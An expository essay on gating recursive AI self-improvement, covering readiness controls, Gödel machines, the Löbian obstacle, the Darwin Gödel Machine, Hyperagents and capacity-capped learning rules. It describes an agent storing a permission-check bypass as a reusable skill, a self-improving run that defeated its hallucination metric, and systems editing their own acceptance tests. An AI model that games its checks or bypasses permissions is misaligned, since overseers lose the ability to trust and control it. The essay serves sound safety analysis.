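# Gating self-improving AI: whether readiness controls can block development routes without measuring capability

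## What a gate on self-improvement is, and what it can show

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. A gate is a rule that blocks a step in this process until a stated condition holds. The step may be small, as when a program replaces a line of its own code, or large, as when a company uses its newest model to help research the next one. The condition may be a mathematical proof, a passed test, a signature, a two-week wait, or a working regulator.

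Some gates depend on a capability assessment, meaning a measurement or judgement of what a system can do or how much it speeds up AI research. Such assessments are hard to make and easy to dispute. A readiness control is a gate whose condition concerns preparation instead, such as safeguards, tests, elapsed time or official approval. Readiness controls are appealing in practice because people who disagree about how capable a model is can still agree on whether a waiting period has ended. But a readiness control may still require a capability assessment, depending on its wording, and evidence from outside the rule is needed to establish what a developer has shown by passing it.

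### Good's argument, and why it became practical

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a later theorist of the same idea, omits this condition when he quotes the passage. Good's argument also assumes, without establishing it, that returns do not diminish rapidly from one round of improvement to the next. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries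 Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) objects to this assumption because discovery by experiment takes time that no amount of intelligence can remove.

For decades no system could attempt any part of this. By July 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, could describe parts of the loop as engineering practice, with models training on data they had generated and rewriting the software around them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude was writing most of the company's merged code. After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, the evaluation nonprofit METR concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, while people still directed the work (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own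 development?*). Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for legislation that would include speed limits on full RSI, and the company adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors. Amodei says models cannot yet build successors without people but could become able to "in the near future" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). The timing is uncertain, and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, said that people with a firm timetable strike him as deluded or selling something (Harvard Gazette, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*).

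### What changes, and who changes it

Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own code, weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), memory, tools or instructions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of a system as S = (B, A, θ), where B is the computing base it runs on, A is everything the agent keeps between tasks (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and θ is the weights. In each round, an updater U generates candidate changes from experience, an evaluator J guides the selection of one, and the system commits it, which produces the state for the next round. The committed change is not guaranteed to make the system more capable or safer. In this scheme, a gate is a barrier between selecting a change and committing it.

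The inventory matters because only some changes are self-reinforcing. An agent that corrects a draft and then forgets the correction has improved only that draft. If it stores the correction as a reusable skill, the change persists. Gong and colleagues reserve the term "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard, from open-ended RSI, in which it also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed concern the bounded kind.

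A gate is therefore unreliable if the system can edit its test, since an update could relax the test and every later update would then pass. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gating machinery must stay physically and administratively outside the system's "write perimeter" (everything the system can alter), with a human veto and periodic external audits. The paper calls safeguards embedded in the system "provably rewritable from within". This argument is persuasive for a check stored among files the agent may edit, but weaker for a permission enforced on a separate machine that the agent cannot access.

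The term "self-improvement" also covers a laboratory whose models help build their successors, although the current model need not alter itself. Good (1962) had already noticed the difference between the two arrangements. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design a better replacement for itself, but that people could get round this by letting the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. In a laboratory, the current model can write training code, generate data, propose experiments or grade the outputs of a model in training, and people then use the results to train another model with new weights. The current model's work changes the training process through its data, reward signals, code or choice of experiments.

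*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models recursive self-improvement as a property of a whole research and development system. Current capability makes research more productive, but only a fraction of that gain survives the development pipeline, and it returns after a delay as capability in a validated successor. The frontier also hardens, meaning that further improvement gets less productive as capability advances. Gates can be sorted by which part of this model they act on. A waiting period lengthens the delay, and a ban on using the newest model for research reduces the fraction of the gain that gets through. Neither directly affects how fast the frontier hardens, so neither can show whether self-improvement would have run away without the gate.

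A rule-maker can require every change to a single self-editing program to pass through one piece of software that accepts or rejects it. But a laboratory has many development routes, or ways of producing a more capable system, such as using a new model to research its successor. Staff can pursue several routes at once, and a rule that governs one doesn't restrict the others.

### Coverage rules and opening conditions

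Every gate has a coverage rule, which defines the systems, developers or activities the gate applies to, and an opening condition, which sets out what must be true before the blocked step may go ahead. Either part can depend on a judgement about capability, as four invented rules illustrate.

| Coverage rule | Opening condition | Where capability enters |
|---|---|---|
| Every model the company trains | 30 days since training ended | Nowhere |
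| Only models that advance the frontier | 30 days since training ended | Coverage rule |
| Every model the company trains | A score below a set limit on a test of research skill | Opening condition |
| Only models that advance the frontier | Safeguards that match the model's abilities | Both |

The rule in the second row requires only that time pass, but if it binds only "frontier" models, it still depends on assessing capability and is not a pure readiness control. Anthropic's own waiting period has this form. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the wait as applying to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", so somebody has to decide whether a model advances the frontier before the wait can begin. Amodei's proposed law works in the same way. According to Diario TI, in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la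 IA de frontera*, it would impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on a much more capable model, with an exception for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

The exception for safety work requires a different kind of judgement, about whether a project aims to make future models more capable. The answer does not depend on how capable the model is, but it can still be contentious. For example, a team that finds a cheaper way to train a monitoring model may have found a cheaper way to train any model.

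Drafters who want to keep capability out of the coverage rule can bind every model, every model that finished training after a certain date, or a list of named developers. They can also use a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Those operations can be counted without testing the finished model. But the people who chose the number presumably had a view about what models trained with that much compute can do. They judged capability once, when drafting the rule, and not again for each model, so the threshold covers weak models that used a lot of compute and misses capable models that used less.

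Opening conditions hide the same difficulty behind words like "adequate". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a capability–control gap, the difference between what AI systems can consequentially do and the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to monitor and interrupt them. The paper acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is shorthand, but it is useful for describing the drafting problem. An inspector can verify that "two named monitoring systems are running" without knowing anything about the model, because that condition concerns only control. Judging whether "monitoring is adequate for this model" requires some view of what the model might do, because that condition concerns the gap. Most safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system or activity is safe enough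 in a stated setting, also require such a view. A safety case could leave capability out only if its argument held however capable the system was.

Trying to avoid these judgements makes sense, because past ones have been poorly supported or imprecise. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of model use, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also faulted the argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated research in full. METR's own investigation in the autumn had much deeper access but still left a wide range. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier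 rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A gate set to close when scores grew at twice the earlier rate could close or stay open on the same data, depending on who interpreted them.

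### Three claims inside "necessary but not sufficient"

People often describe a readiness condition as necessary but not sufficient. The phrase is ambiguous, because it does not specify what the condition is necessary for. Three separate claims are in play:

- The condition is required for permission: if the step has permission, the condition holds.
- The condition is necessary for safety: if the step is safe, the condition holds.
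- The condition is enough for safety: if the condition holds, the step is safe.

A legislature or a company can make the permission claim true by writing a rule that nobody may proceed without meeting the condition. Whether anyone proceeds without permission depends on enforcement. The necessity and sufficiency claims are about how AI systems behave, so no rule can make them true, and neither implies the other.

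Suppose a rule requires a 30-day wait between the end of training and any use of a model in research, and nobody examines the model in the meantime. The permission claim is true because the rule makes it true. The necessity claim fails if even one model would have been safe to use on the first day. The sufficiency claim fails if even one model is as dangerous on day 31 as it was when training ended. The wait could still lower risk if staff used the month for testing and caught some of the dangerous models, even though it would be neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One could show this by comparing how often things go wrong with and without the wait, which is a more modest task than proving necessity or sufficiency.

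If the necessity claim is well supported, a failed condition is strong evidence that the step is unsafe. A passed condition shows that the step is safe only if the sufficiency claim is supported. Sufficiency is far harder to support, because the evidence has to rule out every way the step could go wrong, including ways the test's designers did not think of.

Gong and colleagues give an example that shows how a pass can mislead. A coding agent finds a workaround that bypasses a permission check. It stores the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score for completing its task, and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on that work may inherit the shortcut. An acceptance gate is a test that decides whether a self-editing system keeps a proposed change. If a gate on the skill library measured only completed tasks, the workaround would pass. The pass would accurately reflect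 that the agent got better at completing tasks. Gong and colleagues propose building security checks into the selection of updates, which would stop this shortcut. Passing the stricter test would show that a change had a higher score and no violation of the kinds checked, but not that it was safe in other respects.

### Route substitution

Even if a gate is well drafted, everyone obeys it, and it completely closes a development route, its effect on development as a whole is uncertain, because work can shift to a route that is still open. This shift is called route substitution. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that blocking an essential step on a path to catastrophe can reduce the risk from that path, but that a claim about overall risk requires examining the alternative routes.

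In a hypothetical example, a laboratory runs 100 research projects a month. Fifty use its newest model, 30 use an older model, and 20 rely on people alone. A gate then bars the newest model from research.

| | Newest model | Older model | People alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Gate closed, no work moves | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Gate closed, 30 projects move to the older model | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

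The gate works equally well in the last two rows, since no project uses the newest model in either. But the laboratory loses half its projects in one case and a fifth in the other, and an inspector who checked only for compliance could not tell the two apart. If the gate is temporary, even the smaller loss may overstate its effect, because the 20 projects that did not move may only be on hold until it opens.

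To find out how many projects moved, the inspector needs access to honest records of which model each project used, but no capability assessment. The number of projects doesn't show how much progress they make, however. If each project as originally run counts as one unit of progress, and each of the 30 that moved delivers only half as much with the older model as it would have with the newest, total progress is 50 + 30 × ½ = 65 units, between the two rows of the table. The total approaches 80 if the older model is nearly as good at research, and falls to 50 if it is useless for those projects. Estimating the fraction, assumed here to be ½, requires comparing how much the two models can contribute to research, which is a capability assessment. A rule can therefore close a route without anyone measuring capability, but working out how much the closure slows development requires measuring it.

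## The Gödel machine: requiring a proof before a program rewrites itself

A rule-maker who wants certainty before a system changes itself can require a mathematical proof. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

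### The parts of the machine and the rule for switching

The machine's initial software, p(1), has two parts. A problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for improvements to all of the software, including its own code.

The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers write into p(1). Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what each computation costs and which inputs count as reward. Others set out the designers' assumptions about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the starting contents of memory, including p(1) itself. This last item is not circular, because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program. The final axioms define the goal as a utility function. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine can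 expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at the current time t, and T is the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ. The designers may know only that μ belongs to a set of possible distributions. They can replace this goal with any other that they can write as a formula, such as the worst-case reward.

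The searcher runs many small programs, each of which tries to write a proof. It gives more time to programs with a higher prior probability and doubles the time limits in each phase. The programs can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something they read in the machine's memory. They can also produce a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.

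The gate itself is a single bit, *switchbit*, which starts at 0. A checking instruction looks at the last line of the current proof to see whether it has this form:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The left side is the expected utility if the machine hands control to the rewrite at time t₁, and the right side is the expected utility if it keeps its present code and continues searching. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. If the proof ends in this line and t₁ has not passed, the instruction sets the bit to 1 and runs the rewrite, which may then overwrite almost everything, including the searcher. The machine has no other way to set the bit or run the rewrite.

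The right side makes this stricter than an ordinary test of improvement. Suppose the present code would earn 100 units of reward if it never changed, and a candidate rewrite would earn 120. If further searching would find better rewrites and bring the expected net total to 150, the right side is 150 and the gate stays closed. If searching is slow and the expected net total is only 115, the gate opens.

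Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this to any goal that designers can formalise. If the axioms are consistent, starting a rewrite that passes the gate has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because "keep searching" already includes everything the unmodified machine might find later. "Optimal" here means only that switching now is better than waiting, given the machine's resources and its initial searcher, so the theorem doesn't show that the rewrite is the best program anyone could write.

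### A comparison instead of a capability score

The inequality compares two futures of one machine. It contains no scale of general capability and no threshold, so the test is the same for a weak program and a strong one. The machine has to prove which side is larger, but it doesn't have to calculate either side. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. He suggests it may be easy to prove that this is worth the negligible time the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are.

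The condition still concerns performance, because expected reward depends on how well the rewritten program will do, so it is not a pure readiness control like a waiting period or a signature. But it requires only a proof about one change and one stated goal, not a judgment of what the machine can do in general.

The gate also does not limit capability. Schmidhuber describes a machine with a 100-year life that proves it should spend ten years building faster hardware for itself, and the gate would allow this. Limiting how far a machine may change requires a different kind of mathematical condition.

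The Gödel machine partly addresses the problem of a system that can edit its own test. It can replace its checker only after the existing checker accepts a proof that the replacement raises expected utility, counting its effect on all later rewrites. The protection therefore depends on the first checker and the axioms being correct, rather than on preventing changes to them.

### What a valid proof leaves open

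Of the three claims about readiness conditions, the permission claim holds by construction, because the machine runs a rewrite only after proving the inequality. The other two claims concern safety, and the proof supports neither without further assumptions.

A useful rewrite may have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. Schmidhuber shows that his searcher takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable proof-writing program would take. The constant is 1/P, where P is the prior probability of that program. If the program is 200 bits long, P could be 2⁻²⁰⁰, which makes the constant about 10⁶⁰. The machine could in principle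 rewrite its searcher to speed up the search, but it would have to find the first such rewrite with the original, slow searcher.

Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limits, and that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". He is right about proofs, but people also adopt changes because they work in trials. The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and his colleagues had developed earlier, did this too. It periodically undid self-modifications unless it had observed faster reward after them. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because trials don't necessarily favour provably optimal changes. But in practice, a proof requirement that almost no rewrite can meet blocks useful rewrites as well as harmful ones.

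The axioms may also be false. Suppose they state that a robot's fuel lasts ten hours when it lasts only six. The machine could correctly prove from them that a rewrite for longer trips raises expected reward, and the robot would then run out of fuel. Inconsistent axioms are worse, since in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including the one that permits a rewrite. Schmidhuber acknowledges that real hardware makes errors and suggests a version in which theorems hold only with some probability. This helps when the designers know the error rates, but not when their axioms wrongly rule out the environment the machine is in.

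Finally, a proof that a rewrite increases utility doesn't show that the utility function is a good one. Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not switch to a bogus utility function that promises large rewards, because the switch would have to be an improvement according to the current function. This protects the original goal whether or not it was well chosen. He also describes environments in which reward is highest when the machine becomes "dumb". If the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The proof would be valid, but whether the result is desirable depends on what the designers meant the reward to represent.

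### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty arises when the rewritten machine will still make decisions by proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* and named it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. A "tiling" agent produces successors built on the same pattern as itself. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, such an agent in a deterministic logical system trusts its successor because of a formal proof that whatever the successor concludes will be true.

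Take an agent that controls the valves of a water tank and must never let the tank overflow. It acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. Its designers offer it a successor that uses the same system and the same rule on a faster computer. To approve the successor, the agent needs to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. For any particular action, such as opening valve 7, the argument has two steps:

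- If the successor opens valve 7, then T proves that opening valve 7 is safe.
- If T proves that opening valve 7 is safe, then opening valve 7 is safe.

The first step follows from the successor's rule. Löb's theorem rules out the second as a general principle. If T can prove "if T proves X, then X", it can already prove X. So if T could prove such a statement for every X, including 0 = 1, it would prove that 0 = 1. The agent can therefore take the second step only for actions that T already proves safe, and it cannot generally endorse a reasoner exactly as strong as itself.

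The agent could avoid the problem by checking every action in advance, but then the successor would add little, because it is useful for finding solutions that the agent can't foresee. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat this as a general problem of how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even when they are far more intelligent.

This weakens Schmidhuber's claim that one proof covers all later self-changes. His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. A mathematician outside the system can assume this, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Even the example of doubling the searcher's speed looks less simple, because finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is good. The obstacle matters less when the machine can justify a change without assuming anything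 about later proofs, for instance when it can show that one fixed action earns the maximum reward.

One way around this problem is for the agent to reason in a stronger formal system than its successor, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. But each generation then has to use a weaker system than the last, which can't continue indefinitely. Other constructions let every generation rely on the next without this decline, but they can produce a different error, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent that must press a button at some point can prove each day that a later version will press it, and so put it off forever. They show that, in one model based on formal logic, naive approaches either make this mistake or leave the agent unable to justify rewrites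 that are obviously safe.

Researchers have also explored limiting trust to a finite but unspecified number of further steps, and replacing proof with probability, so that an agent can regard its own beliefs as nearly accurate without claiming certainty. These results are about idealised agents. A cruder option for engineers is to keep a fixed checker that no agent may rewrite. Every successor must satisfy the same checker, and the people who built the checker vouch for it, but the system can no longer rewrite every part of itself.

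### The Darwin Gödel Machine

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no Gödel machine was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. But the Darwin Gödel Machine, a prominent system built from such agents, drops the proof requirement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, the effect of giving a coding agent an extra testing tool depends on the underlying model's training and on the task, even though the tool might seem certain to help. They therefore test each change on coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of programming problems.

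The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it. The model's weights stay frozen, so the agent can change its tools and workflow but not θ. Each round runs as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
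3. The system tests the new agent, first on ten tasks and then on more if it does well.
4. The new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase. The system discards the others.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to be accepted, so the gate is looser than the phrase "benchmark test" implies. The score mainly affects how often the system later picks an agent as a parent. This was deliberate, because a change that lowers the score now may lead to a better agent several rounds later. Two such drops occurred in the ancestry of the best agent on one benchmark. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but only with a proof that it would be worthwhile.

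Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better file viewing, a step to validate code patches, and a record of what earlier attempts had tried and why they failed, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a page by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the agent that makes the changes from being modified, gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that self-modification contributed to the improvement.

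The Polyglot result also shows how a gate's test can overstate the ability of the systems it selects. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since 50 tasks is a small sample. At least some of the improvement carried over to other problems, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot without having trained on it.

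Zhang, Hu and colleagues report a more direct failure in a side experiment on reducing hallucination, where one run improved its score by defeating the measurement instead of fixing the problem. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-modification could amplify misalignment over generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the code changes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. They call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient indicators of general AI development", but this claim is about progress and does not guarantee safety.

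### Hyperagents

The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit one important part of the self-improvement process, the human-written procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change. The design also assumed that an agent that gets better at coding gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for coding, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own software.

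Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed that restriction in *Hyperagents* (March 2026). A hyperagent combines the agent that does the task and the agent that proposes changes in one editable program, so it can rewrite how it generates improvements. In the previous section's terms, this is recursive development and not only a lasting change to tools or memory.

The results are medians of five runs of each experiment. On a test of predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, accuracy rose from 0 to 71 percent. The starting figure exaggerates the gain, because the first agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. On designing reward functions for a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A version of the older system that people had customised for these tasks reached 59 percent and 0.348, and neither score differed significantly, in the statistical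 sense, from the new system's.

The stronger evidence that hyperagents got better at improving comes from moving them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers froze the part that proposes changes and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The original version achieved a median gain of zero. Versions developed on the other two tasks gained 0.630, and transferring only the part that proposes changes gained 0.620. These versions had developed general methods, such as tracking performance across rounds and recording what had failed. But when the whole system kept improving for 200 rounds, it reached a final score of 0.640 starting from a transferred hyperagent and 0.610 starting from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

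Their safety limits depend largely on what the hyperagent cannot edit. In the main experiments, the researchers kept the evaluation procedure and the selection of parents fixed, partly for safety, although a preliminary experiment explored improving parent selection automatically. The agents ran in isolated environments without general access to external networks or any access to the final test tasks. The researchers acknowledge that withholding those tasks "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy", meaning the scores that guide the search. They also warn that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards like isolation may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable.

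### The return of capability assessment

Both systems assess capability in every round because they score agents on benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine does so when it checks that a new agent can still edit code, and again when it uses scores to choose parents. The original Gödel machine needed only a proof about the consequences of one change. Its successors became feasible by dropping the proof requirement, but their gates cannot be closed without measuring the system. Later designs add safety checks to the acceptance test, which then covers more but still requires that measurement.

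A system that uses a better measure still has to estimate capability. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that earlier systems assume an agent with a higher benchmark score will produce more promising modifications later. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system instead guides its search by the productivity of an agent's "clade", meaning the agent and its descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original question of where a rewrite will lead. But the system estimates the answer from how well agents perform, so a developer who wanted to avoid arguments about capability would have to defend an estimate of how capable an agent's descendants will be.

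## Two mathematical gates that limit how far a system can change

A Gödel machine may change its program by any amount, as long as it proves that each rewrite raises its expected utility. Two more recent proposals limit the change. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, cap the variety of models that a self-modifying system may choose from, so that it can still learn reliably from data. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes accepting only changes that stay within a set distance of a version that has already passed a full safety check.

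### Learning from examples

A program that learns from examples can do well on the examples it has seen and badly on new ones. Learning theory studies when this can be ruled out. In the standard setting, all examples come independently from one fixed source, and the learner picks a model from some family, usually the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. The family is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some finite number of examples is enough, whatever the source, for the chosen model to have a high probability of doing nearly as well on new examples as the best model in the family. The number may depend on how close to the best the designers want the model to be, and with what probability.

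Whether this is possible depends on how rich the family is. The usual measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the straight lines that divide a sheet of paper into a "yes" side and a "no" side have a VC dimension of 3, because they can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen. A family that can produce any labelling of the training examples can fit pure noise, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model will do well on new examples. For yes-or-no questions, a family is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

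### When learnability survives self-modification

Ordinary learning theory keeps the family of models fixed, but a self-modifying system can replace it, for example by adding features or layers. Wang and colleagues consider every family H that a system could reach under its own rule for accepting edits. Their theorem states that learnability survives self-modification if and only if a single finite number K bounds the VC dimension of all of them:

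sup VC(H) ≤ K < ∞, taken over every reachable family H

The "if" direction holds because, when capacity is at most K, the error on m training examples is within roughly √(K/m) of the true error for every model in the family at once, so the model that does best on the examples is close to the best available. The "only if" direction uses a classical lower bound. To get the error below ε in a family of VC dimension k, a learner needs examples in proportion to k/ε. If k can grow without limit, no fixed number of examples is enough for everything the system might become.

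The cap has to apply to all the families the system could reach, taken together, which is stricter than the condition's wording suggests. A family that contains only one model has VC dimension 0, so it satisfies the cap. But a system that can choose among all such families after seeing the data can fit anything. The proof avoids this by assuming that every reachable family lies inside one larger reference family whose own capacity is at most K.

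The theorem also assumes that edits don't weaken the machine the system runs on. Wang and colleagues give the example of learning a cutoff k among the whole numbers, where the answer is "yes" for every number above k. This family has a VC dimension of only 1, but a learner with fixed memory cannot store an arbitrarily large k, so it cannot learn the family in general. If the system may edit its own hardware, bounded capacity is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

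To explain why a system would give up its ability to learn, Wang and colleagues use a simplified version of Schmidhuber's rule. The system makes any edit that it can prove will immediately raise its utility, without considering whether to keep searching for a better one. Suppose utility never falls when the model fits its data better, and includes a small bonus for capacity. If the system can always add capacity without losing fit, it will do so forever, and every proof along the way will be valid. The argument relies heavily on the bonus, which directly rewards growth. Without it, the theorem still shows that the guarantee fails if the rule permits unlimited growth, but not that the system would choose to grow.

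### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that keeps a system on the learnable side of the boundary. The designers set aside a validation set, which is a batch of examples that the system does not train on. The system may adopt an edit only if it passes two gates:

- Validation: the new model's error on the validation set is lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ.
- Capacity: the new model belongs to a reference family whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a cap that depends on the number of training examples m.

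Here τ is the real improvement the designers require, and ε is the most that validation error should differ from true error for any model under the cap. ε counts twice because validation error may overstate the old model's true error and understate the new one's. Up to a constant factor, ε is √((K(m) + log(1/q))/n), where n is the size of the validation set and q is the chance the designers accept that this bound is wrong.

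For example, suppose a system has m = 10,000 training examples. Wang and colleagues suggest a cap proportional to √m, which could give K = 100. With a million validation examples and q = 0.05, ε is about 0.01. If τ is also 0.01, an edit must lower the validation error by about 3 percentage points.

| | Validation error | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 20% | 50 | |
| Edit A | 16% | 80 | Accepted |
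| Edit B | 12% | 140 | Rejected |

Edit A passes both gates. The present model's true error is at least about 19 percent and the new model's is at most about 17 percent, so the edit is a real improvement unless the estimate of ε was wrong. Edit B scores much better on the validation set, but its capacity is over the cap, so the value of ε no longer applies. The rule rejects Edit B because there is no guarantee that its apparent gain is real rather than a result of fitting noise.

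The calculation of ε covers every model under the cap at once, so the system can use the same validation set to judge many edits. This guards against the kind of overstated score that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced. But the designers must fix the cap and both margins before they look at the validation set.

A fixed cap eventually stops self-improvement, because each accepted edit must lower the true error by at least τ. If τ is one percentage point, the model starts with an error of 20 percent, and the best model under the cap has an error of 10 percent, at most ten edits can pass. Wang and colleagues suggest raising the cap as the system collects more data. No single K then bounds the system's whole lifetime, so the theorem's uniform guarantee no longer applies. A weaker guarantee holds if K grows like √m, because the possible shortfall, √(K/m), still shrinks as m grows. With K = √m,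 the shortfall is 0.1 at 10,000 examples and about 0.03 at a million.

### Capacity and capability

"Capacity" in this theorem means the richness of a family of models, not what a system can do. A family containing only one program has VC dimension 0, even though that program might beat every chess grandmaster. A family that can memorise any labelling of a million random images has a VC dimension of at least a million but may have no useful skill. A capacity gate can therefore work without a capability assessment. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking simple stand-ins for capacity, such as the number of parameters in a network, the size of a searchable document collection, or the number of functions in an agent's library. The validation gate measures performance, though only on one task, so the Two-Gate rule is not a pure readiness control.

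The numbers are unworkable for large models if taken literally. For a common type of neural network with W parameters, Wang and colleagues bound the VC dimension by a constant times W log W. With 7 billion parameters and a constant of 1, that is about 160 billion. A cap of √m would require about 2.5 × 10²² training examples, while large language models train on about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words). Such models often do well on new examples even though their capacity is far above the level at which the theory guarantees it. Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized model may work well, but a system that adds capacity over hundreds of edits accumulates risk.

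Their evidence for this is a small experiment in which they trained simple classifiers on 150 examples, flipped 35 percent of the labels at random, and let the system keep adding increasingly complex polynomial features. The Two-Gate rule ended with a test error of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for a policy that accepted any extra capacity as long as training error did not rise. With that many flipped labels, no model could expect an error much below 0.35, so the Two-Gate result was close to the best possible. But the two policies differ in both gates, so the comparison doesn't show how much the cap contributed. Extra capacity also does the most harm when data are very noisy and examples are few, so this is weak evidence about large networks.

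In a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that people correct a system by giving it new information, so a system that can no longer learn from corrections is unsafe even if it behaves well today. In a toy test, they gave the same corrective training to a model that had stopped at a training limit and to one that had continued past it. Accuracy on held-out corrections rose by 0.50 percentage points in the first model and 0.44 in the second. The reported spread in each figure was more than 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues do not present the test as evidence about advanced systems.

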